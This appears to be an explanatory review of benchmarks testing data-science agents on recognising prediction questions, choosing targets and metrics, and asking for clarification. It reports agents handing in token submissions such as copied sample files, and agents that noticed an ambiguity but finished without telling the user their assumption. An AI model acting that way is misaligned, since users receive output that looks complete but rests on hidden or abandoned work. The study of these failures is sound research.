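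Other factors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A model may ignore a hint and look up an answer anyway, and its misreading then stays in the last column. The reference system also received the profile *x′* ready-made, whereas the agents had to extract it from a chatty message even when they had hints. If an agent overlooked the child on the insurance plan, that error would also appear in the table as weak modelling.

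The marking adds some uncertainty. A DeepSeek model extracted the answers from the replies, and human checkers agreed with it in 71 of 72 cases. But when Ji and colleagues had a GPT model mark the same replies, the scores for single estimates fell by about 0.08, which is more than Gemini, GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek gained from hints. Much of this effect should cancel out as long as one judge marks both sides of a comparison, but it is still a reason to treat a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 with caution.

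A cleaner experiment would add only a sentence to the prompt telling the agent that the answer is not in the table and must be estimated. Without that experiment, the fairest reading of TopBench is that failing to recognise that a question calls for a prediction hurt Qwen3-Instruct's performance a lot and the stronger models' performance modestly, at least on single estimates.

A better set-up might also reduce the modelling loss. TopBench's agents could see error messages and the output of their code, but they lacked the fully specified task and running score that Huang and colleagues gave their agent. Even with both, that agent could miss useful links between distant tables or information buried in long text.

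### RDL-Bench

Results for the same ability are much better on RDL-Bench. Cheng and Luo collected 4,040 questions over seven real databases, on subjects such as online retail, banking, college basketball and flights. Of these, 3,081 are lookups, some quite complicated, and 959 (23.7%) require predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions, a database researcher inspected every one, and Cheng and Luo revised or removed 382.

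To test recognition, the benchmark uses a language model as a *router*. The model reads the question and a description of the database, then decides whether to send the question to a system that writes database queries or to one that makes predictions. It also has to name the relevant tables and the form of the answer. Cheng and Luo tested three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared them with random choice and with a perfect router that was given the right category.

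| Router | Correct route | Right tables (F1) | Lookup score | Yes/no predictions correct | Error on numerical predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| Llama 8B | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.91 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 1.06 |

The last three columns show results for the whole system, after the chosen component has answered the question. The components are the same in every row, so the differences come from routing. Claude and Qwen 32B match the perfect router on lookups, and Claude comes close on predictions. For these two models, routing is a smaller problem than answering the lookups, where even the perfect router scores only 0.44.

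The accuracy figures look less impressive given the mix of questions. If the test questions have the same mix as the full set, where 23.7% call for a prediction, a router that called everything a lookup would be right 76% of the time, so random choice at 49% is a weak baseline. With that mix, Qwen 32B's 5% error rate would mean it missed about a fifth of the predictions if every error was a prediction routed as a lookup.

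The results for the whole system suggest that something like this happened. Qwen 32B's lookup score was as good as the perfect router's, so it can't have misrouted many lookups, but its accuracy on yes-or-no predictions fell from 0.87 to 0.72, a drop of about 17%. Despite its 95% routing accuracy, Qwen may therefore have the tendency Ji and colleagues found, with perhaps one prediction in five going to a system that can only look things up. Claude's errors also seem to fall mainly on predictions, but there are fewer of them and they lower the scores less.

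Llama 8B made the opposite mistake, classifying most lookups as predictions. Its accuracy was 0.29, slightly above the 0.24 it would have scored by calling every question a prediction. If it caught all the predictions, it got only about 7% of the lookups right, which is consistent with its lookup score of 0.03, about 7% of the perfect router's 0.44. Unreadable replies can't explain the result, because the system treats them as lookups, which would have raised the accuracy towards 0.76.

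Llama 8B's accuracy on yes-or-no predictions was 0.43, but it should have been close to 0.87 if the model had routed nearly all the predictions correctly. Perhaps it often chose the right route but named the wrong form of answer, since it also got the form right only 29% of the time. It was fairly good at finding the relevant tables, with a score of 0.78. Cheng and Luo conclude that finding the data and recognising what kind of question someone has asked are separate skills.

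The benchmark probably overstates how well the routers do, for two reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the lookups and the predictions from separate instructions, and it then had to sort questions it had written itself. Cheng and Luo tested whether Claude had an advantage on its own questions, using 100 lookups written by Qwen, and found no sign of one, but they tested only answering lookups, not routing. Qwen 32B's 95% is some reassurance, since it was sorting questions that another model had written.

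The other feature is that the benchmark supplied the entity, the target and the time window once a question was routed to one of the trained prediction models. An agent would normally have to choose these itself, so the 0.87 for yes-or-no predictions is higher than we should expect in practice.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The simplest explanation is that RDL-Bench gives the model more help. The instructions for writing its predictive questions required them to ask about the future, which is a strong clue. The router must also choose explicitly between two routes. Its prompt describes both, with the predictive one for "a future or unobserved outcome", and includes three worked examples.

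TopBench's agents get neither kind of help on most questions. Many questions are about things that are true now but missing from the data, such as which of two apples is the good one. One type of request, to identify all patients with malignant tumours, reads exactly like an instruction to filter a table, and it would be one if the new patients had a diagnosis column. The prompt lists the files and columns, but the agent has to work out that the diagnosis column exists only for past patients.

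Some of the evidence suggests that Qwen3-Instruct can recognise when a question calls for a prediction, but needs a prompt to consider the possibility. Qwen2.5-32B, which is older and much smaller than the Qwen3-Instruct model in TopBench, chose correctly between two labelled options 95% of the time. Qwen3-Instruct, without labelled options, mostly filtered rows, but it seems unlikely that the newer and larger model is worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. When Ji and colleagues named the type of task in their hints, Qwen3-Instruct trained models much more often, as we would expect if it had lacked a prompt to consider prediction.

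But the explanation is incomplete. A reference to time doesn't always help. The man with the insurance question says "this year" and mentions a bill he should prepare for, yet Qwen3-Thinking still searched for him in the table. Llama 8B had both the clue and the explicit choice, and did worse than chance. The benchmarks also measure different things. A router only has to output "Predictive", while a TopBench agent has to act on that conclusion over several rounds of code and may return to filtering.

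Swapping the conditions would settle whether the explicit choice or the wording of the question matters more, but nobody seems to have run that experiment. One half would give TopBench questions to a router with two labelled options, and the other would give RDL-Bench questions to an agent with only a database and a code tool. Models should do well on the first half and badly on the second if the explicit choice matters more, and the reverse if the wording does.

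Other datasets don't help much here because they don't require a system to choose between a prediction and a lookup. *ODTQA-FoRe* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 28,507 questions about property prices in ten Chinese cities, built from templates that use 98 expressions for future periods, such as "next month" or "first half of the year". The paper's system retrieves past prices, forecasts the next 12 months, and then answers from the forecast. Since it forecasts every time, it can't mistake a question about the future for a lookup. This design suits a service that only answers questions about the future, but the shop owner will also have questions about the past, such as how many mugs sold last week.

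The owner's two earlier questions differ in this way. "How many orders will we get in December?" is like an RDL-Bench question because it names a future period. If an agent returned last December's total, the owner might notice that the figure was for the wrong year. "Which customers should we worry about before the holidays?" is closer to a TopBench question. It mentions a time, but "worry" could describe how customers look today, so a list of people who haven't ordered lately would seem like a good answer.

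### Newer models

The newest models in the published TopBench results are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the newest in RDL-Bench is Claude Sonnet 4.6. More recent models may well make the mistake less often. Gemini 3 Flash already gained little from hints, and the strongest of the three models in RDL-Bench routed best.

*Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a forecast is worth buying. In each of 1,251 cases, an agent set the capacity of an electricity or cycle-hire system for a coming day. It could plan from past demand for free or spend credits on forecasts from specialised models. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, spent 2.5% of its credits, all on cheap short-range forecasts. Its plans were about as good as those of a fixed policy that always bought forecasts from a much more expensive model, and it had the best overall score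 when the cost of forecasts was included.

On 16 of the cases, Nagashima also tested Astra with two sets of instructions, one that mentioned only the quality of the plan and one that also counted the cost of forecasts. With the second set, Astra spent 98.5% less and its plans were only 1.6% worse. The smaller models that Nagashima ran locally all did worse overall than a simple rule based on past demand at the same hour.

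So a current model can use forecasts with good judgement when the setup makes clear that forecasting is part of the job. Nagashima's prompts stated the objective and the agents had forecasting tools, which makes this test closer to RDL-Bench's two labelled routes than to TopBench's bare file. The test doesn't show whether Astra would forecast if the shop owner gave it a table of orders and asked whom to worry about.

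## Choosing what to predict and how to score it

Once the shop owner's agent recognises that "Which customers should we worry about before the holidays?" calls for a prediction, it still has to choose a target and an evaluation objective. It could predict whether each customer will stop ordering or whether their spending will halve, and it could deliver a list of names or a probability for each customer. Ambig-DS, the benchmark on which Stoisser and colleagues found that agents committed to the wrong target, tests these two choices separately. It pairs each fully specified task with a version that leaves one of them open.

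### When the agent should ask

In the benchmark's notation, the agent receives an observation *o* = (*p*, *d*), where *p* is the prompt and *d* is the data. It must choose a framing *θ* = (*T*, *M*), where *T* is the target and *M* is the evaluation objective. The other parts of the task, such as the usable inputs, stay fixed. *C*(*o*) is the set of framings that are still reasonable after someone reads the prompt and examines the data. A fully specified task has one such framing, but the owner's question has at least three because the data don't rule out any of the three readings of "worry".

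An agent should ask if and only if *C*(*o*) contains more than one framing. Committing to an unintended framing without asking is silent misframing. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of data agents, uses the broader term *silent failure* for any case in which an agent finishes without raising an error but its output is wrong or incomplete. Silent failure also covers bugs, which a careful reviewer could find in the code.

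Almost every request leaves something open, so an agent that took the rule literally would ask questions constantly. Stoisser and colleagues narrow the rule with a checklist for their ambiguous tasks. The alternatives must be reasonable, the data must not rule them out, and choosing between them must change something a competent analyst would do. The edit must also leave the rest of the task intact. Language models and human reviewers screened 149 tasks against the checklist, and 112 were included in the benchmark.

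The rule still gives a framing with a 2% chance of being right the same weight as one with a 50% chance, and it has no penalty for interrupting the user. Ignoring these probabilities hardly matters for the target tasks, where the benchmark makes two candidates about equally plausible, but it does matter for the metric tasks.

### Hiding the target

The 51 target tasks come from DSBench, a collection of modelling tasks on tables. One of them asks for a forecast of hourly bike rentals. The original prompt tells the agent to predict "count", and the training data has a column with that name. Stoisser and colleagues make the target ambiguous in four steps:

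1. They rename the true target val_1 or val_2, and give inputs such as temperature and wind speed names like f_01 and f_02.
2. They build a second candidate, the decoy, and give it the other name. To do this, they take the inputs that are least correlated with the true target and add them up, after putting them on a common scale, so that each row gets a score. They then sort the rows by score and hand out the true target's values in that order, with the smallest value going to the lowest score.
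3. They add noise to the decoy until a standard model can predict it about as well as it predicts the true target.
4. They have a language model rewrite the prompt to say "predict value", and they give the answer file a neutral heading. The test data contains neither candidate.

The second step is easier to follow with numbers. Here are four invented hours from the bike data:

| Hour | True rentals | Score from other inputs | Decoy |
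|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 200 | 0.3 | 90 |
| 11 am | 40 | 1.2 | 200 |
| 5 pm | 90 | −0.8 | 10 |
| 11 pm | 10 | −0.5 | 40 |

The two columns contain the same four numbers, so they have the same average and range, but their rank orders are uncorrelated. An agent that plots or summarises each column separately will see no difference between them.

The third step didn't always work. The difference in predictability was at most 0.02 on 29 of the 51 tasks and at most 0.10 on 44, but it reached 0.30 on the bike task, the worst case. There the decoy is easier to predict, with an *R*² (the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.64 against 0.34 for the real rentals. An agent that tried both columns and kept the one with the better score would pick the decoy.

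### Hiding the metric

The 61 metric tasks come from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Stoisser and colleagues change only the prompt in these tasks. In one, the agent must predict whether an aerial photo contains a cactus. The original prompt specifies that the score is AUROC, calculated from predicted probabilities. The edited prompt refers only to "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". The agent is still told to fill in a column called has_cactus, but not whether to use probabilities or hard labels (1 or 0).

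Suppose a model gives these probabilities for six photos, and the agent gets hard labels by rounding them:

| Photo | Cactus? | Probability | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | yes | 0.80 | 1 |
| C | no | 0.60 | 1 |
| D | yes | 0.45 | 0 |
| E | no | 0.30 | 0 |
| F | no | 0.10 | 0 |

AUROC compares each photo that has a cactus with each photo that doesn't, which makes nine pairs. The probabilities put eight of the nine in the right order, for a score of 89%. The hard labels produce several ties, which count as half, and the score drops to 67%. The agent lost 22 points by rounding the same model's output. Hard labels do even worse on log loss, a metric that penalizes confident mistakes. Photo D has a cactus, but its hard label gives that a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite unless the software caps it. If the metric is accuracy, though, the agent should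 submit hard labels, and these get four out of six right.

scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, a guide from a widely used Python library, sets out which output suits which metric. The choice matters for numerical targets too. If a customer has a 60% chance of spending nothing next month and a 40% chance of spending $100, the best single forecast is $0 under absolute error, which rewards the median, and $40 under squared error, which rewards the mean. A shop owner who wants to add up the forecasts to plan stock needs the second kind, since the first could predict no sales at all. The guide advises analysts to use the metric they have been given, and otherwise to start from what the prediction is for.

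### How often agents chose the wrong target

Stoisser and colleagues tested five models as agents in OpenCode, a framework that lets a model write and run code. Each agent did both the original and the ambiguous version of every task. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than a baseline, and 1 means it matched the best known result. The last column leaves out the 6–16% of runs that gave no valid answer.

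| Agent | Score, original | Score, ambiguous | Right target | Wrong target | Wrong, among valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 55% | 39% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 43% | 43% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 26% | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 27% | 63% | 70% |

Most of the lost score comes from choosing the wrong target column. On the ambiguous tasks, runs that used the right target averaged between 0.70 and 0.85, depending on the agent, and runs that used the wrong one averaged between 0.13 and 0.17.

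The benchmark gives agents almost nothing from which to infer what a user wants, so their errors don't show that they are bad at inferring it. With two matched candidates, even an expert analyst who couldn't ask the user would be wrong half the time, the same as guessing at random. The true target is val_1 in 31 tasks and val_2 in 20, so an agent that always chose val_1 would be wrong 39% of the time, and one that always chose val_2 would be wrong 61% of the time. The observed error rates span almost exactly the same range, from 39% to 63%.

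Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did worse than coin flips, which would be wrong that often less than 1% of the time. A tendency to choose the last column would explain most of this, and would be natural because tables often put the target last. An agent can also be wrong in a third way, by inventing a target.

Gemini 3 Flash did this on the bike task. It decided that val_1 and val_2 were the original dataset's "casual" and "registered" columns, which count two kinds of rider, and trained a model to predict their sum. The idea was clever, because in the original data that sum is the total number of rentals. But both of those columns had been removed, and the agent had added the real total to the decoy. It could have noticed that val_1 and val_2 contained the same set of values, which would almost never happen with counts of two different groups of riders. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, still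 much better than most runs that predicted the wrong target, presumably because one of the two columns in the sum was the correct target.

Stoisser and colleagues tested whether anything in the data reveals the true target. They tried six methods, including comparing how predictable the columns were and showing the task to strong language models. The methods picked the right column between 49% and 63% of the time, and none was clearly better than chance. With only 51 tasks, the test could have missed a weak clue, but even the best result isn't good evidence of one, since always choosing val_1 would have been right 61% of the time.

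The agents don't seem to have been guessing on every task. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.63 on the original tasks but 0.85 on the ambiguous ones where it chose the right target, and the other four agents show similar gaps. If the choices had been random, the tasks an agent got right should have been about as hard as the others. Stoisser and colleagues suggest that the agents found the right target more often on tasks that were easier to disambiguate. So a few tasks may contain clues after all, perhaps where the decoy was a poor match or the agent recognised the competition.

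Better inference would barely change the wrong-target rate. An agent would have to ask the user to reduce it, so the rate is best read as a measure of failing to ask. It is also weak evidence of which agent is better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 could come from a tendency to pick the first column.

### Column names without meaning

Real databases rarely have columns called val_1 and f_03, and meaningful names would help an agent choose a target. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) measured how much language models rely on column names when estimating numbers directly from a few examples. With five examples, *R*² was about 0.30 higher with the correct names than with anonymous ones. Names from an unrelated field gave no detectable improvement, so the benefit seems to come from what the names mean. Choosing a target is a different task, but it should draw on the same knowledge.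 An agent that found columns called "orders_next_90_days" and "newsletter_clicks" would have a good idea which one the shop owner cared about.

We should therefore expect agents to choose the right target more often in practice than in Ambig-DS. However, a meaningful column name can also make an agent overconfident. If the shop's database had a column called "churned", an agent would probably use it as the target without checking what it recorded, even if the column only marked customers who had asked the shop to delete their accounts.

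Hiding the column names is also meant to make the source harder to recognise. Bordt and Nori (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, showed that many popular tables were in language models' training data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) argues that public datasets from sites such as Kaggle are almost certainly in the training text, and reports that this affects test results mainly where column names or values are meaningful. The bike task shows that a model can still recognise a dataset with anonymous columns. The edited prompt still described the setting, and Gemini 3 Flash evidently recalled two columns that it couldn't see. The shop owner's database won't be in any training text, so recall of the data can't help or mislead the agent there.

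Agents also make choices without asking the user when the names are natural. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, includes a task that removes the year from a request for World Bank data. The environment had records for several years, and Gemini 3 Flash saved a chart without asking which year the user wanted. In *MUSE* (2026), a study of a tool for steering data-science agents, crashes and syntax errors were rare, but users often received results that looked complete and rested on questionable assumptions. Neither paper reports how often agents choose the wrong prediction target, so how often they misframe ordinary requests is still unknown.

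### Wrong metrics and token submissions

On the metric tasks, an agent can fail silently either by building a proper model for the wrong metric (misframing) or by handing in a token submission, such as a copy of the sample file or the same value in every row. A language model read the record of each run five times, and the majority vote decided the run's label. A human reviewer changed 5.9% of the labels.

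| Agent | Score, original | Score, ambiguous | Right metric | Wrong metric | Token submission | Both failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 75% | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 72% | 11% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 54% | 18% | 21% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 | 0.23 | 51% | 13% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.11 | 0.05 | 38% | 13% | 49% | 62% |

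Claude Haiku 4.5 made the rounding mistake from the cactus example in a competition to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed. The competition used AUROC, but the prompt didn't say so, and the agent submitted zeros and ones. It scored 0.340, compared with 0.589 when the prompt named the metric.

The combined range of 16–62% overstates the harm from a missing metric, because many of the token submissions had little to do with the metric. When Stoisser and colleagues let the agents ask about the metric, wrong-metric runs fell to 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to zero for the others. Token submissions stayed at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell only from 49% to 46% for GPT-5.4 Nano. These two agents were probably giving up on competitions they found too hard. Claude Haiku 4.5's token submissions, however, fell from 21% to 5%. If we count only the failures that went away when agents could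 ask, the missing metric caused silent failure in between 5% and 34% of runs.

The classification also misses some of the harm. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest drop in score, 0.09, but it rarely built a model for the wrong metric. Among runs classified as using the right metric, it averaged 0.30 when it couldn't ask questions and 0.37 when it could. The two averages cover slightly different sets of tasks, but the gap suggests that knowing the exact metric helps even an agent that has guessed roughly the right one. For example, some of the competitions score only the top few predictions or average over several columns in an unusual way.

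Inference helps on these tasks, unlike on the target tasks. An agent can often guess the metric from the type of problem. It can also hedge on a yes-or-no task by submitting good probability estimates, which will often score well whether the metric is AUROC, log loss or one of several others. It can't hedge between Karim and Ruth, because under one reading of the request only Karim is a worry, and under another only Ruth is. The smaller drops in score don't show that a missing metric matters less than a missing target, because the two sets of tasks come from different benchmarks and use different scales.

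### What the agents noticed and what they reported

An agent that doesn't mention the gap may have missed it, or may have noticed it and carried on. To tell these cases apart, Stoisser and colleagues had a language model examine each agent's working and its final message separately.

In 64% of its runs on the target tasks, Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its working that the target was unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 42% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 30%. The two smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never did, though they made vague remarks about it in around half of their runs. On the metric tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made a passing remark about the metric being unclear in 9% of runs, and the other four models made none.

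Agents that noticed the problem rarely raised it with the user. Only GPT-5.4 ended any runs with a statement like "I assumed X, so let me know if you wanted Y", and it did so in just 4% of its target runs. The figure in the paper's introduction, zero for all five agents, is therefore slightly too low.

Calling the rest "silent" is somewhat harsh, because the agent's final message sometimes named the column it had used, though without presenting it as a choice. This happened in 75% of Gemini 3 Flash's target runs, 65% of GPT-5.4's and 12% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A user who knew the data could catch a mistake from such a message, but only if they realised that other targets were possible, and nothing in the message indicates that.

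In the ambiguous condition, nobody had invited the agents to ask questions, and the prompt for the target tasks ended with an instruction to run the code themselves and produce the file. An agent that stopped with a question instead of producing the file would have scored zero, so these runs are not good evidence that agents won't ask. They are better evidence that agents don't flag their assumptions, because an agent could have added a sentence about them to its final message without penalty.

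*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) shows that agents don't always ask about missing or altered requirements, even when they are allowed to. The paper tested agents on simulated tasks whose requirements had been removed or changed, and let them ask about those requirements. In a simulation of school science experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 62 damaged tasks that it had completed in their original form, and in 59 of those failures it never asked a question. That proportion is inflated because a good question earned the agent the full original task, so the episodes where it asked would mostly have ended in success and not been counted. Still, the agent could have avoided those 59 failures by asking, which carried no penalty.

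The newer models in *AM-Bench* also seldom requested clarification. When instructions were incomplete, they did so in 8.5–10.7% of runs under three of the four programs that ran them, and in 26.6% under the fourth. The rates differed more between programs than between models, which suggests that they depend a good deal on how developers set up an agent. AM-Bench covers general computer work such as setting file permissions, so its rates may not carry over to prediction.

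### What one question recovers

In a third condition, Stoisser and colleagues let each agent ask one question before modelling. The agent could first look through the data but not fit any models, and then had to write either a question of under 50 words or "NONE". Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.6, had access to the right target or metric. It answered truthfully, but only what the agent had literally asked, so an agent had to ask about the target to learn it.

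On the target tasks, asking a question recovered between 60% and 90% of the lost score. The wrong-target rate fell to 4% or less for both Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 18% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 24% for GPT-5.4. On the metric tasks, every agent recovered at least three quarters of the loss. Because the model answering Claude Haiku 4.5's questions came from the same family, Stoisser and colleagues repeated the runs with GPT-5.4 answering instead. Haiku's gain on the target tasks changed only from 0.20 to 0.18.

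These results show that the agents can use the missing information once they have it. Stoisser and colleagues used two prompts to test whether the agents can also tell when they need it. The permissive prompt let the agent ask one question or write "NONE". The conservative one added that it should ask only if the prompt and data weren't enough to solve the task, and that unnecessary questions would carry a penalty. Each cell gives the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, followed by the share of fully specified tasks. A perfect agent would have 100 / 0 in every cell.

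| Agent | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

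Under the permissive prompt, most agents asked about nearly everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question on every task, including the clear ones, so its questions don't indicate whether it had noticed a gap. The recovery figures must come from this prompt or a very similar one, because GPT-5.4 never asked about a metric under the conservative prompt. They therefore show how much an agent gains when it asks almost every time, while asking the user many unnecessary questions.

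Most of the unnecessary questions were poor. On clear target tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about matters of taste. On clear metric tasks, Gemini 3 Flash mostly asked for things outside the answerer's role, such as modelling advice. Poor questions may also explain GPT-5.4's remaining errors. It asked a question on 94% of the ambiguous target tasks but still used the wrong target on 24%, so some of its questions were probably about something other than the target.

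The conservative prompt stopped agents from asking too often, but several then failed to ask when they should have. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask. That fits the results on the metric tasks and those of most agents on the target tasks, but the two Gemini models were nearly perfect on the target tasks. Those tasks may have been easy, though, because two oddly named columns that are both absent from the test data are a conspicuous sign that something is missing. The database contains no such sign of what the owner means by "worry".

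The agents' decision not to ask about the metric is also partly defensible. The conservative prompt told them not to ask if they could solve the task with what they had, and GPT-5.4 chose the right metric in 72% of runs when it couldn't ask, compared with 79% when it could. A human analyst might well not ask either if they expected to be right that often and faced a penalty for bothering people. We would still expect the analyst to mention the assumption afterwards, but GPT-5.4 did not invite correction in any of its metric runs.

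Real users would be less helpful than the answerer, who always replied, knew the answer and told the truth. If the shop's agent asked which column was the target, the owner would have to say there isn't one. If it asked whether to optimise AUROC or log loss, the owner probably wouldn't understand the question. Asking "Will you phone a few customers or send vouchers to everyone at risk?" would settle much the same point in terms the owner could answer, but the benchmark gives an agent no reason to phrase it that way. However, the benchmark also limits the agent to one question, whereas in most real conversations it could follow up. Stoisser and colleagues therefore treat the recovery as a test of whether the missing information is enough when it is supplied perfectly, not as a forecast of how much a real user would add.

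## Choosing a target that fits the decision

Ambig-DS hid the columns' names, so agents had to guess which column to predict. Many requests do name a column, but people usually want a prediction because they have a decision to make, and the column they name may not measure what that decision depends on. If it doesn't, an agent can predict the column accurately and still lead them to the wrong choice.

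### How people choose a target

Human data scientists don't usually start with the right target column either. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) report on six months of ethnographic fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They describe turning a business goal into a prediction task as an uncertain process that involved many people. Some versions of the task were chosen even when others seemed morally preferable. Passi and Barocas argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on the choice of task as on any property of the finished model.

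For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects, and watched them work through a hypothetical one. In textbook measurement, someone who wants to know about students' maths ability designs a test and then collects the scores. The data scientists mostly started with existing data and a vague concept, such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing, and needed a column that could stand in for the concept, called a *proxy*. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever is at hand.

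The data scientists tried to satisfy five criteria: validity (whether the target captured the concept), predictive performance, simplicity, portability and the resources the work would take. When a candidate failed on one of these, they might *swap* it for another or *compose* several outcomes into a single target, then check the criteria again. Some gave up on a project when nothing worked. Passi and Barocas observed a team that changed its outcome because the data for the first one weren't available, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as swapping.

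An agent for the shop could use the same strategies. If it couldn't predict which customers would halve their spending, it could swap that target for "no order in 90 days", or compose the two into a label for customers who meet either condition. But the agent can measure only some of the criteria by running code. It can score how well a model predicts each target, but not how well the target matches what the owner means by "worry". An agent that tries several targets and keeps the one with the best score will therefore favour targets that are easy to predict. Human data scientists face the same temptation, but they at least know they swapped the target and can tell the client.

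### Cost in place of need

A well-known example of a misleading proxy comes from American healthcare. Care-management programmes give extra help to patients with complex needs, and the health systems that run them want to enrol the patients who will need the most care. No database has a column for need, so one widely used algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, a plausible proxy because sick people generally cost more.

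*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) summarises a 2019 study of that algorithm by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. The algorithm's cost predictions appeared well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But at the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. Costs reflect access to care as well as illness, so patients who have trouble getting treatment have lower costs for the same disease.

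This model would have looked good in every comparison of predicted with actual costs, and a more accurate model of costs would have had the same fault. Finding the fault required a separate measure of how ill people were. If the database has one, such as a count of chronic illnesses, an agent can compare it with cost and report where they diverge. If not, the agent can still tell the user that it predicted spending, although they asked about need.

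The shop has a milder version of this problem. If the owner's supplier ran out of green tea for two months, green tea drinkers will have placed few orders, and a target based on orders will understate their interest.

### When past decisions changed the outcome

A column can measure the right thing and still mislead, because someone may already have acted on the risk and affected the recorded outcomes. Zhang and Coston call this *decision dependency*.

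Their main example is a child-protection hotline. When someone calls about a child, a worker decides whether to open an investigation ("screen in") or close the case ("screen out"). Families with an open case may get counselling and home visits. The recorded outcome is re-referral, which means another call about the same child within six months. A worker deciding on a new call wants to know how likely re-referral is *if the agency does nothing*. But for the children the agency helped, the records contain only what happened after the help.

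Let *X* be what the agency knows about a child at the time of the call, and let *A* be 1 if it opened a case and 0 if it didn't. *Y* is the recorded outcome, 1 for a re-referral and 0 for none. *Y(0)* is the outcome the child would have without a case, and *Y(1)* is the outcome with one, but nobody observes both for the same child.

- **E[Y|X]** is the average recorded outcome among children with features *X*, under whatever mix of decisions the agency made in the past. A model trained on all the records estimates this.
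- **E[Y(0)|X]** is the average outcome that children with features *X* would have if the agency closed all their cases. This is what the worker needs.

Under certain assumptions, it's possible to estimate the second quantity from the same records by training only on the children whose cases the agency closed. The derivation has two steps:

1. E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, A=0]. This assumes *conditional ignorability*: among children with the same recorded features, whether the agency opened a case had nothing to do with how the child would have fared without one. The closed cases are then representative of all children like them.
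2. E[Y(0)|X, A=0] = E[Y|X, A=0]. This assumes *consistency*: for a child whose case the agency closed, the recorded outcome is the outcome without a case.

The right-hand side of the second equation contains only recorded quantities, so an ordinary model can learn it. The method also needs *overlap*, meaning the agency must have closed some cases of every kind it wants predictions for. Finally, a decision about one child must not affect another child's outcome.

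The same assumptions give the size of the mistake. If *q* is the share of children with features *X* whose cases the agency opened, then

E[Y|X] = E[Y(0)|X] − *q* × (E[Y(0)|X] − E[Y(1)|X]).

The recorded rate understates the risk by the share of children who got help multiplied by how much the help reduced their risk. So the error is largest for the groups an agency helped most often and most effectively, which will often be the groups it had most reason to worry about.

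### A high-risk group that looks safe

Suppose a hotline has records of 2,000 children in two groups of equal size. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Decision | Children | Re-referred | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several earlier calls | case opened | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Several earlier calls | case closed | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Several earlier calls | **all** | 1,000 | 150 | **15%** |
| No earlier calls | case opened | 100 | 15 | 15% |
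| No earlier calls | case closed | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| No earlier calls | **all** | 1,000 | 195 | **19.5%** |

A model trained on all the records estimates a 15% risk for children with several earlier calls and 19.5% for the others, which ranks the groups in the wrong order. If the agency followed that ranking and closed the first group's cases, re-referrals in that group would rise from 150 to about 600. A model trained only on the closed cases estimates 60% and 20%, which is the right order. The formula also gives 15% for the first group across all the records, since 60% − 0.9 × (60% − 10%) = 15%.

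An analyst can get the same answer in two other standard ways. One is to train a model on everyone, with *A* as an input, and set *A* to 0 when making predictions. The other is to weight each closed case by one divided by the share of similar cases that the agency closed. The agency closed a tenth of the first group, so each of the 60 re-referrals counts ten times, which gives 600 out of 1,000, or 60% again.

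An ordinary test score would favour the wrong model. In new records made under the same policy, about 15% of the first group would have a re-referral, so a prediction of 15% would score much better than a prediction of 60%. An agent that revised its work to improve that score would undo the correction.

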